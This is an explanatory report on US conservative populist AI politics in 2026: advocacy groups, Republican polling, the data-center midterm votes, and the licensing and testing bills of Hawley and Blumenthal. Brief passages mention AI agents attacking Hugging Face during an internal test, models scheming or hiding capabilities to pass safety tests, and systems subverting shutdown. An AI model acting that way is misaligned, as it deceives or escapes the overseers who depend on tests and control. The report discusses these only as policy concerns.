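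On May 18, the group published a letter to Trump from more than 60 of his supporters. The signers asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before companies deploy them. They compared such models to nuclear systems and aircraft and mentioned the design of biological weapons, break-ins to critical infrastructure and the manipulation of financial markets. "We must have mandatory testing and government approval," Bannon said in Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*.

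The letter is the clearest case so far of populist anger turning into a demand for AI safety legislation, or at least for the same rule by executive order. The rule amounts to licensing and would cover even the small, Trump-friendly company in the earlier example. The signers repeated familiar complaints about "unelected elites" who experiment on the public, but their demand concerned severe harm.

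The letter had no visible effect on policy. Axios reported that even the administration officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval. Three days after the letter, Trump dropped a plan to sign a weaker order calling for voluntary industry controls. NDTV noted that people blamed his allies in Silicon Valley.

In the summer, Humans First turned to data centers and called protests for July 18 in at least 125 places, 16 of them in Texas, according to The Straits Times' *US data centre protests go national as backlash grows* (2026). Organizers wanted open decisions about new sites, protection of water and other resources, well-paid union jobs and a way to hold developers to their promises. Kremer and some others opposed a data center moratorium such as New York's.

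A company could meet all of those demands and still release an untested frontier model. The focus on data centers gave Humans First a local issue that angers people, and probably a larger following than a letter about biological weapons could have won. It also moved the group somewhat away from the purpose for which the Center for AI Safety founded it. In October the group released a broader "America First" platform that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*).

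### The charge that Humans First is a front

Critics on the right call Humans First "astroturf", a campaign that hides wealthy backers behind a show of popular support. They link it to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers and have long worried about AI. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and major Democratic donor, is one of the movement's main funders. According to The Dossier, the foundation he finances, now called Coefficient Giving, has given the Center for AI Safety more than $12 million.

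The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, makes the broader accusation that the effective altruism movement spent $5.9 billion over six years and that Republican-connected lobbyists were hired "to provide them cover". The total includes left-of-center causes and nonprofit grants as well as lobbying, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI policy.

Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* cites NBC's finding that one prominent Humans First organizer had come from the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump, and that another senior figure had worked to turn out voters for Kamala Harris. Berrien adds that Humans First used Action Network, an organizing platform for progressive causes. For the July protests, the group's website listed an Illinois Green Party chapter as organizers outside Chicago. Fox also found sparse attendance in footage from five protests.

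In the Washington Examiner, Kremer answered the charge about money by saying that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, and that Humans First was already independent when she arrived and had accepted nothing from him. She accused many of her critics of taking money from the AI companies, though the article gives no names. In Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), Chris Barron, the group's spokesman and a campaigner for Trump in 2016, said of the left-wing protesters that MAGA had always been partly about converting people into Republican voters.

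Much of the charge is accurate. A safety nonprofit created Humans First, lent it money and supplied its first staff, so it is hard to call the group's origins "grassroots". The claim about left-wing organizers is also true, and The Straits Times independently found a left-leaning man helping to lead a July protest in California.

Much less evidence supports the claim that left-wing billionaires direct the group today. The Dossier's *Astroturf Exposed* (2026) asserts that the group receives their money but traces no payment to it after the loan. A gift to the Center for AI Safety some years ago does not show who funds Kremer's work now. A public list of donors would be better evidence than her word.

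Schachtel made a shrewder point about the change in April. He wrote that an authentic movement cannot switch from bipartisan to conservative over a weekend because its members would revolt. He took the absence of a revolt as proof that someone was secretly directing the organization. It could equally mean that the organization, then two months old, had few members.

His allegation of censorship does not fit the May letter well. The signers asked for tests of dangerous models, and their main examples were weapons, hacking and finance. But they also warned of threats to election integrity and of targeted disinformation, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. That warning gives conservatives who remember how social media companies used the word "disinformation" enough reason to be suspicious.

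### Whether the supporters mean what they sign

Donors can fund an organization without inventing its members' opinions. Even Schachtel conceded that Bannon's and Beck's skepticism might fairly be seen as genuine, the product of years of commentary on transhumanism and Silicon Valley, and that the organizers had "harvested" views they did not create. Allen published a book against transhumanism, with a foreword by Bannon, before Humans First existed. Bannon has also publicly contradicted Trump on the subject, which would be unusual for a paid spokesman.

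Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, had no public role in the debate until he heard that a friend's relationship with an AI companion had nearly destroyed a marriage. He then hosted a discussion at his church with the leader of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit. According to the Miami Herald, he was persuaded, spoke at other churches and helped write teaching materials for faith leaders. The Alliance receives donations from AI safety donors with ties to effective altruism, but there is no reason to think Grayston's views are insincere.

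He wants "common-sense regulation", which could mean almost anything. Bart and Amy Snyder, Indiana farmers who support Trump and describe themselves as hard-core Republicans, sued over a data center planned 300 yards from their home. Their anger is sincere, but it has nothing to do with testing frontier models. Vagueness is a bigger problem for AI safety legislation than bad faith, because a person may honestly hate what the companies are doing and still have no opinion about whether a federal office should issue permits.

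Some signatures on the May letter are better evidence than others that support for licensing has spread beyond the safety organizations. Jason Van Beek's is no evidence of this, since he works for the Future of Life Institute. Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, and Kremer chairs the group that wrote the letter. The signatures of Bannon and Ryan Girdusky of the 1776 Project PAC, a right-wing political committee, are stronger evidence. The Decoder also counted dozens of pastors and regional activists among the signatories. Their signatures are the letter's best evidence that licensing can appeal to ordinary conservatives, though a pastor might have signed out of concern about children using chatbots, without considering how licensing would work.

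### The argument over courting the right

Safety organizations look for conservative allies because a federal law cannot pass the Senate without Republican votes. They also want to keep AI safety from becoming identified with one party, as climate action did. If the only people warning about AI are progressives and San Francisco nonprofits, many Republicans will reject the warning because of who is giving it. Kremer can reach people whom effective altruists are unlikely to reach, and her complaint about different lexicons is an argument for letting each side organize separately.

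*Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and calls ideological discomfort "essential for a broad coalition". It argues that the populist movement will happen regardless, so reformers should try to direct it. The post notes that Alexei Navalny worked with white supremacists against Putin. It also credits the Civil Rights Act to a conservative president, but Lyndon Johnson, who signed the act, was a liberal Democrat. The actual history supports the post's argument better, because the bill's supporters needed Republican senators to end a filibuster.

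Some objections come from the left. Spitfire News warned that Democrats help pass such laws but then have little say in how they work, because the Trump administration or governors like DeSantis will enforce them. At the Manhattan meeting, nearly everyone raised a hand when asked if they feared mass surveillance, but Humans First was supporting the Florida bill, which would probably have required companies to check users' ages, and perhaps their identity documents. An alliance that hides such disagreements may break up when its members have to draft a bill.

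Disclosure is a more practical problem. The Center for AI Safety's role was bound to become public, and then opponents could dismiss the May letter without discussing biological weapons. By August, conservative outlets were disavowing the group. A source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all". The source had an interest in belittling a critic, but what happened to the May letter is consistent with the claim. Safety organizations that fund conservative groups would do better to announce the funding themselves on the first day.

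Courting the right could also make the issue more partisan, which it is meant to prevent. Democrats have already found that they can attack Trump by attacking the industry. Senator Chris Murphy said that "the AI industry controls this White House", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. At the September assembly, Sanders called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing" shortly before Bannon took the stage. A Republican senator who might accept mandatory testing on its merits has little wish to speak right after an attack on Trump.

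Conservative groups that stay loyal to Trump avoid the problem, but they have to ask their supporters to back the president while opposing one of his main economic policies. Barron told Axios he was confident that Trump "will understand what the base of his party wants", which assumes that the base agrees with Humans First.

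## Republican voters and the 2026 elections

Most Republican voters tell pollsters that companies should have to test powerful AI systems before releasing them. There is much less evidence that they choose candidates on that basis. Data centers were the AI issue that reached the ballot in November 2026. Most Republicans didn't want one nearby, but they mostly voted for Republican candidates.

### Support for testing and government approval

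Five polls from 2025 and 2026 asked Republicans about testing or safety rules for AI. Groups with their own views on AI policy commissioned three of them. The polling company Morning Consult ran the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules. *AI Toplines* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute, also an advocacy group. *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* comes from the Institute for Family Studies, which endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The other two polls are a 2025 Gallup survey, reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, and *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation.

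| Poll | Respondents | Question | Republicans' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI, May 8–10, 2026 | 750 Republican voters | Should companies test voluntarily, should the law require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, or should there be no testing standards? | 17% voluntary, 71% required, 12% none |
| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters of all parties | Should government safety review before public release be voluntary or required? | 24% voluntary, 62% required |
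| Institute for Family Studies, May 7, 2026 | 1,000 Americans | Do you support the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety before release? | 90% of Trump voters for, 3% against |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | US adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 79% yes |
| Program for Public Consultation, July 30–August 7, 2025 | 1,202 adults | Should AI that makes important decisions about people have to pass a government test before use? | 84% in favor |

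The Maryland question is the least relevant to frontier models, because it concerned programs that make decisions about such things as medical care, loans and jobs. But it is the best evidence that people can still support regulation after reading the arguments against it. Respondents read the case for and against before they answered. Majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the claim that too much caution would hurt innovation, but 79% of all respondents still favored the test.

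Government approval, which Trump's supporters demanded in their May letter, goes further than testing. Among Republicans in ARI's poll, 81% said the federal government should have the authority to delay a release if national security experts had found a serious cyber or biological threat, and 8% said it should not. The question assumed that the threat was established, but in practice companies and officials would argue about whether it was. In another ARI question, 50% chose a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives new medicines, and 41% chose government approval before release. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, so the two answers describe nearly the same policy, and the result can't show how many Republicans prefer approval to testing alone.

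Answers also depend heavily on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute asked whether the law should ban AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or leave AI systems unregulated. Republicans chose the ban by 56% to 24%. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, 69% chose those and 18% chose the ban. Most Republicans in that poll wanted some regulation, and a ban was the only kind the first version of the question offered.

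Few Republicans trust AI companies to supervise themselves. In the ARI poll, 82% of Republicans agreed that "Big Tech companies" should not supervise themselves, though that wording probably raised the number. The AI Policy Institute asked more neutrally whether companies or the federal government should lead on safety standards, and Republicans preferred the government by 61% to 25%.

Voters as a whole disagree about who should oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a poll of 1,001 registered voters on December 12–15, 2025, in which 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The AI Policy Institute found that 47% of Republicans would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law. Another 20% would let states set their own rules without that limit, and 20% would forbid them to regulate AI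 at all. Voters were much more united against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports a YouGov poll of 763 people who had voted in 2024, who opposed blocking state regulation for ten years by three to one.

### The pace of AI and rivalry with China

Republicans are more divided than Democrats on whether AI is developing too fast. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC on September 24–28, 2026, 64% of adults said it is (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About three-quarters of Democrats said so but only about half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Most Republicans and most Democrats agreed that the government should keep AI under human control,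 but Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and to competing with China.

The national figure had hardly moved since February, when Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63%. The two pollsters worded their answer options differently, but the summer's incidents, including the July attack on Hugging Face, don't seem to have changed many people's views on how fast AI is advancing.

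CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults on September 16–18, found that many people want to slow AI down and also beat China at it. These goals are compatible only if China slows down too, which would probably require an agreement. Republicans' support for such an agreement depends on how it is described. Six in ten Republicans chose independence when Fox News (2026) asked in May whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. When the AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards, 49% of Republicans were in favor and 33% against. Support was 77% when ARI described Trump sitting across the table from China and forcing it to accept American rules.

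### Trump's effect on Republican opinion

Trump's name may have helped produce that 77%, and support could fall if he campaigned against mandatory testing. An experiment could measure his influence by telling a random half of Republicans that he favors testing and the other half that he opposes it, but none of these polls did this.

When an Institute for Family Studies poll described vetting as a White House proposal, 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters supported it. When the poll asked about testing for national security and family well-being without mentioning the White House, the two groups supported it equally. Mentioning the White House may therefore explain the 11-point gap. But the same people answered both questions, and the second described a different kind of test.

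The timing of the polls also favored testing. In early May 2026, the White House was considering a mandatory review. Before asking whether the law should require tests, ARI told its respondents about Trump's interest in testing and his remark that advanced AI needed some safeguards. Later that month, Trump dropped even an order for a voluntary review. The AI Policy Institute polled in June, but it too told respondents that White House officials were considering a formal review. Support among Republicans might well be lower if pollsters told them what Trump said in September, when he called the warnings a hoax.

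The Maryland survey is some evidence that Republican support doesn't depend on Trump's approval. The White House had recently argued against regulation in its AI Action Plan, but 84% of Republicans still wanted the government test. Most of them had probably never heard of the plan, though.

Republicans were already less anxious about AI than Democrats earlier in the year, so the September gap between the parties on AI's speed may not be a sign that Republicans were starting to follow Trump. In a survey from February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their jobs or hours to AI, compared with 50% of Democrats.

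### Data centers and dangerous models

Data centers make the AI industry visible in local communities. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, reported in Talking Points Memo (2026), 65% opposed building them in their own communities. Opposition was 76% among Democrats, 67% among independents and 52% among Republicans.

Some AI safety advocates see opposition to data centers as opposition to AI itself. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who said that data centers represent people's fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as the rising price of energy. The August survey gives this view limited support. When respondents explained their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of life nearby and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the companies that make it. A quiet data center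 with its own clean power supply would address most of the other complaints.

Republicans are less negative about AI than about data centers. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 51% of Republicans called AI good for society and 47% called it bad, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats.

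Republican voters worried much more about hacking than about extinction. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk that AI would break into secure computer systems, and 83% of Republicans in ARI's survey were at least somewhat concerned that criminals, terrorists or foreign governments would use AI to harm Americans. A bill requiring AI testing would probably appeal to more Republicans if it were presented as a defense against hackers rather than extinction, even if the tests were identical.

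In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% of Republicans agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems and that Congress should address it. The poll shows that Republicans would accept action on loss of control, but it is weak evidence of how many worry about it, because people tend to agree with any reasonable statement that an interviewer puts to them.

### Exit polls and ballot measures

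A poll can show how many people agree with a policy without showing whether it would change anyone's vote. The November elections provide some evidence about what changes votes, mostly on data centers. Nazzaro and Frazin report that in NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Some 76% would oppose one in their community. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* says the question about congressional votes covered AI and data centers together, so a voter who feared rogue AI and a voter who feared a higher electricity bill could have given the same answer.

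The combined figure of 56% does not measure how many votes data centers changed, because a voter can call several issues major, and a lifelong Democrat who calls data centers crucial was going to vote for the Democrat anyway. Voters ranked the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy above data centers. Democrats also considered data centers more important than Republicans did, according to UA.News' *US voters back data center restrictions in 40 votes*, which relays CNBC's reporting. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area, and that they predominantly voted Republican.

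Some Republicans may still have switched. In April, 13% of Republicans told Fox News (2026) that Democrats would handle AI better, which could decide a close race if they voted on that issue. In the August survey, opponents of local data centers preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%. Much of that gap exists because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centers, but the researchers still found a link between opposing them and preferring the Democrat after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. But some people may have chosen a Democrat first and picked up the objection to data centers from the campaign, since Democrats and their allies spent $140 million on advertising about it.

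Local ballot measures let people vote against data centers without voting against their party, and opponents of data centers won nearly all of them. In an early count by UA.News, opponents had won 40 of 41 votes. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* later counted 47 measures, of which 44 went against data centers, one went in their favor and two were undecided. The one in their favor was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings before the city approves large industrial projects.

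The measures ranged from limits on energy use to outright bans. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that voters in Kansas adopted a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Most of the votes were in Ohio, a state that Trump carried three times. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that 79% of voters in Sunbury backed a ban on large facilities and 87% in Perry backed restrictions. Such results would be hard to reach without many Republican votes. Voters in Piqua also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a data center for Meta.

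The towns that voted were not typical, however, because many had a project planned nearby or an organized campaign against one. The majority against data centers was much smaller across Ohio as a whole, where 55% of adults opposed them in their communities, according to a university poll cited in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

### Why the Republican losses prove little about AI

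Several prominent Republicans who had supported the AI industry lost in November. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) used its own ratings of lawmakers to argue that AI supporters were the most likely to lose. Of the 15 House Republicans it counted as losing, 13 (87%) had "booster" scores. The article gives the Senate figure, two out of five, as 60% instead of 40%. It may have counted a third senator, who had received more money from AI boosters than any other candidate.

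Even if correct, the percentages would prove little without the same figures for the Republicans who won. If 87% of House Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters, supporting AI made no difference to an incumbent's chances. This is quite possible, since the average Republican in Congress leaned toward the boosters on data centers. Newsweek also published its tally early, the day after the election. By November 19, Democrats had flipped 44 House seats, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026).

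A party that does this badly nationwide loses incumbents for many reasons. The New Republic looked closely at Jeff Van Drew, a New Jersey Republican who won by 17 points in 2024 and lost by three in 2026. Developers were building an unpopular data center in his district. He had supported the project before backing away from it, and its investors had donated to his campaign. Zack Mullock, the Democrat who beat him, wasn't sure how much the data center had mattered, though the race seems an ideal case for the view that AI cost Republicans their seats. Mullock said voters most often asked whether he would be a decent human being, and also complained about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

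Other Republicans changed position and still lost. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas called his state the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025, then said in 2026 that it would stop issuing new permits for data centers. He lost, as did Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, who had also changed position and was running for the Senate. Voters may have doubted that the two men meant it, or may have been voting on other issues.

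The best evidence that data centers hurt a particular Republican is an internal memo that the National Republican Senatorial Committee wrote before the election. It warned that data centers were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", referring to Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) quotes the memo's prediction that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians across the country "will not go near the next one". Husted did lose. The memo can't show that he would have won otherwise, but the prediction may come true whatever caused his defeat. Republicans who believe they lost seats because of data centers have a reason to change their votes in Congress.

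### Hawley's data-center moratorium

Josh Hawley was the most senior Republican to respond by calling for a national halt. In May 2026 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, had proposed a milder measure to protect consumers from higher electricity rates caused by data centers. Hawley answered "Only with voters" when Lightman, in *Data center battles started in the states. Now it’s at Congress*, asked whether he saw any momentum in Congress.

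On November 11, eight days after the election, Hawley posted a list of actions he wanted Senate Republicans to take before they lost their majority. Townhall's *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the list. "MORATORIUM on data centers" is second, after defunding Planned Parenthood and before suspending the gas tax. The post doesn't give a reason for the moratorium, its length or conditions for ending it. Politico called Hawley the "highest-ranking Republican to back a nationwide moratorium", as quoted in The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026).

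Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March to impose a moratorium on AI data centers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026), most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea at the time. Some said it would give China the lead in AI. Townhall objected that Hawley's version would sacrifice long-term growth for short-term popularity.

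Any national moratorium might delay dangerous models by limiting the growth of computing power, but companies could keep using their existing data centers or build new ones abroad. The Sanders bill would at least give them a reason to accept safety rules, because its pause would last until strong national safeguards were in place, while Hawley's post includes no such condition.

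## Licensing and government testing before release

The supporters who wrote to President Trump in May 2026 wanted the government to approve dangerous AI models before companies release them. Senator Josh Hawley had proposed much the same thing in September 2023, when he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal published an outline for a law that would require developers of the most capable models to get a license. They never turned it into a full bill. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a milder measure that would make developers take part in federal tests. It would not let the government refuse a release because of a bad result, though some news reports describe it as an approval system.

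### The 2023 framework

The senators' outline, called the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, grew out of hearings in a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which Blumenthal chaired and on which Hawley was the senior Republican. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licenses. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, also wanted an agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI instead. In July, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks.

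Blumenthal and Hawley announced the framework on September 8, a few days before another hearing, where Brad Smith of Microsoft supported licensing and William Dally of Nvidia dismissed uncontrollable AI as science fiction. Kilpatrick's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI (Sens. Blumenthal and Hawley)*, a law firm's note on both events, calls the framework a blueprint for comprehensive legislation.

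The five-paragraph framework, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would have required companies to get a license if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. A small maker of facial recognition software would therefore have needed a license even if its product could never cause a catastrophe.

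An independent oversight body would have issued the licenses and could have audited applicants. It might have shared its enforcement powers with state attorneys general, and it would have reported on AI's economic effects, including on employment. Strict conflict-of-interest rules were meant to keep the industry from capturing the body or hiring away its officials, a risk that would naturally concern populists.

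To hold a license, a company would have had to maintain programs for managing risks, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting adverse incidents. These conditions apply to a company's procedures, and the framework doesn't settle whether a company with excellent procedures could release a model that had done badly in its own tests. An official with the power to withhold a license would presumably have stopped the release, but Congress would have had to write the standard.

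Licensing was the part that bore most directly on severe harm. The other four parts covered a lot of ground:

- **Liability.** Victims could have sued AI companies, which Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* expected might lead to a spate of lawsuits.
- **National security.** Export controls and sanctions would have kept advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries.
- **Transparency.** Developers would have had to disclose information about their models' training data, limitations and safety, and to label deepfakes. The oversight body would have kept a public database that included serious incidents.
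- **Consumers and children.** People would have had a right to human review of important decisions that companies made with AI, and there would have been strict limits on generative AI for children.

### Why no full bill followed

Blumenthal told a Connecticut news outlet he hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). None came. Several things made the next step hard, and no single one seems to have been the cause.

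A licensing law would have been hard to draft. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that a government can't license AI developers before defining the elements of a license. Somebody would have had to decide which models were "sophisticated", which tests to require and what result was good enough. Supporters could agree on a one-page outline without answering those questions.

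The Senate's leadership was another obstacle. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, had formed his own bipartisan working group on AI. Its 2024 report recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing and safeguarding the technology. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* notes that Congress did little to follow up even on that report. A licensing bill from two senators outside the group would have competed with the group's work for Schumer's attention.

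AI companies became less keen on licensing after Republicans won the Senate and the White House in November 2024. In May 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had asked another Senate committee for licensing two years earlier, told Ted Cruz's commerce committee that a European-style system of prior approval would be disastrous.

The failure is weaker evidence about conservative populists than it might appear. Democrats controlled the Senate for more than a year after the framework came out and could have taken it up, and Hawley had already endorsed it.

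### What the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act requires

S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days after enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later rules.

The bill applies to any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which requires much the same process as passing a bill.

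A "developer" is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use. Taking steps to start a training run also counts, so the duties begin before a finished model exists. They could also apply to quite small firms. The small, Trump-friendly company in the earlier example, whose model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, would be covered if it took a very large model that someone else had published and adapted it for biology, but not if it trained its own model with little computing power.

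Each developer would have to take part in the program and, if the Secretary asked, hand over materials that could include the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it). Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties. Deploying means releasing the system, selling it or giving anyone access to it outside the developer's custody, so it includes publishing the weights for free. Violating these duties or the limit on deployment would carry a fine of at least $1 million per day.

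The department would offer classified tests of how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Its testers would need to be at least as skilled as likely attackers at jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Adverse incidents include threats to critical infrastructure and the risk that an enemy uses the system as a weapon. They also include "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", so the test program would cover populist complaints about jobs and corporate power as well as loss of control over AI.

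The definition of loss of control is very broad. It covers a system that subverts its own shutdown, but also one that behaves contrary to its instructions or "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". Read literally, this includes a chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French. The definition of "scheming" is narrower and covers behavior that deceives the people who design or operate the system, for example by hiding what it can do. Under the bill, the definitions only determine what the testers look for, so their breadth would probably lead to some wasted effort and alarming statistics. It would be a serious flaw if companies had to pay a fine whenever a model met one of the definitions.

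Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and update it every year. The plan would have to include recommended standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, as well as proposed ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. In effect, the Energy Department would do the drafting that the two senators did not do in 2023. The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

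S. 2938 has no separate duty to report an accident after release, although the 2023 framework made incident reporting a condition of a license and the FRONTIER Act would also require it.

Hawley promoted the bill by talking about national security, civil liberties and labor protections in his office's press release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). Neither he nor Blumenthal mentioned superintelligence or loss of control there, though the bill defines both. Leaving them out was probably good salesmanship, but it means that a conservative who liked the press release hadn't necessarily endorsed the idea that AI might escape human control.

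### Participation is not approval

The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) wrote that developers would have to submit information to the Energy Department "for testing and approval". Nextgov also referred to federal approval in its headline, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), and described the fine as a penalty for operating without "government clearance".

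The bill does not create an approval process. The department would have to give each participant a formal report on the risks it found, but it would have no further role in that release. A company could learn from the report that its model was very good at designing pathogens and still put the model on sale the next day. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, a statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, more accurately described the bill as requiring companies to submit systems for testing and penalizing those that don't.

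The misreading is partly understandable, because the bill doesn't define "participate". An energy secretary might insist that a company is still participating until the tests are over, so a slow enough test would have the same effect as a refusal. Coyle (2025), in *Review*, a commentary by a writer on chemical security rules, accepted that the bill gives the department no regulatory power, but still called it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation, partly because nothing in it forbids that. But a federal agency can't license anyone unless Congress grants it that power, and a bill doesn't grant a power merely by not forbidding it. Delay is the more realistic worry, and Congress could address it by setting a deadline for the department to finish testing.

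The bill also gives the Secretary no power to take over a company, though people often misread it that way. The department would have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. Those options would appear in a report to Congress and have no legal force, so Congress would have to pass another law to authorize a takeover. Still, the word "nationalization" helps opponents attack the bill, and deleting it would not weaken the bill because the department could still study any option it liked.

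### A model with 3 × 10^26 operations

Suppose the bill is law and the program is running. A company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. Its staff use the model internally for 60 days, and then the company sells public access to it for 30 days. The company does not take part in the program at any point.

The duty to take part would begin when the company took steps to start the training run. The ban on deployment would apply only from the day of release, because internal use keeps the model in the company's custody. The company would therefore owe at least $60 million for failing to take part during the 60 days of internal use and at least $30 million more for the 30 days on sale, a minimum of $90 million, plus $1 million for every day of training. On the sale days the company would be breaking both rules, and if a court counted the violations separately,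 the minimum would be $120 million, not including the training days.

The company's lawyers would surely contest the first $60 million. A developer has to hand over materials only on request, so if the department had never asked for any, the lawyers could argue that there was nothing yet to take part in. If that argument succeeded, only the $30 million would remain.

If the company had joined the program at the start, its internal use of the model would have been legal whatever the model did. This gap matters because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal test. The department could at least have asked to examine such a model before its release. That September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter to Senate leaders calling for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The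 conservative Institute for Family Studies was among the signers.

The fine is small for the companies most likely to owe it. A developer with revenue of $36.5 billion a year, a plausible figure for one of the largest in 2026, takes in $100 million a day. The minimum daily fine equals about 14 minutes of its sales, and the full $90 million is less than one day's. If the new model raised revenue by only 2%, it would bring in twice the minimum fine every day. A court could impose more, because the bill sets no maximum, but the bill gives no guidance on how much more. Large companies have other reasons to obey a federal law, such as keeping government contracts, but a fine set as a share of revenue would deter them better than a flat sum.

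### What a license would add

Under licensing, a model stays off the market until an official approves it, whereas S. 2938 lets a developer that has done what the department asked release its model even if the government takes no further action. A slow licensing office can therefore hold back useful products, while mandatory testing without a veto can leave the public exposed if a company ignores a warning.

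Mandatory tests would still do some good. Officials would know about a dangerous model before its release and could warn hospitals or banks, or use whatever other powers they had to stop it. If the company released the model anyway, the federal warning in its files could hurt it badly in a later lawsuit, though classified results might never reach the victims' lawyers.

There is also a case for testing first and licensing later, because nobody yet knows how to test reliably for scheming. A system that deceives its testers may pass. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models get more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, carried by WPXI). A license based on poor tests could give the public false confidence. The drawback of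 waiting is that the department's plan would arrive almost a year after enactment, and Congress would then have to pass another law, which it has so far found very difficult.

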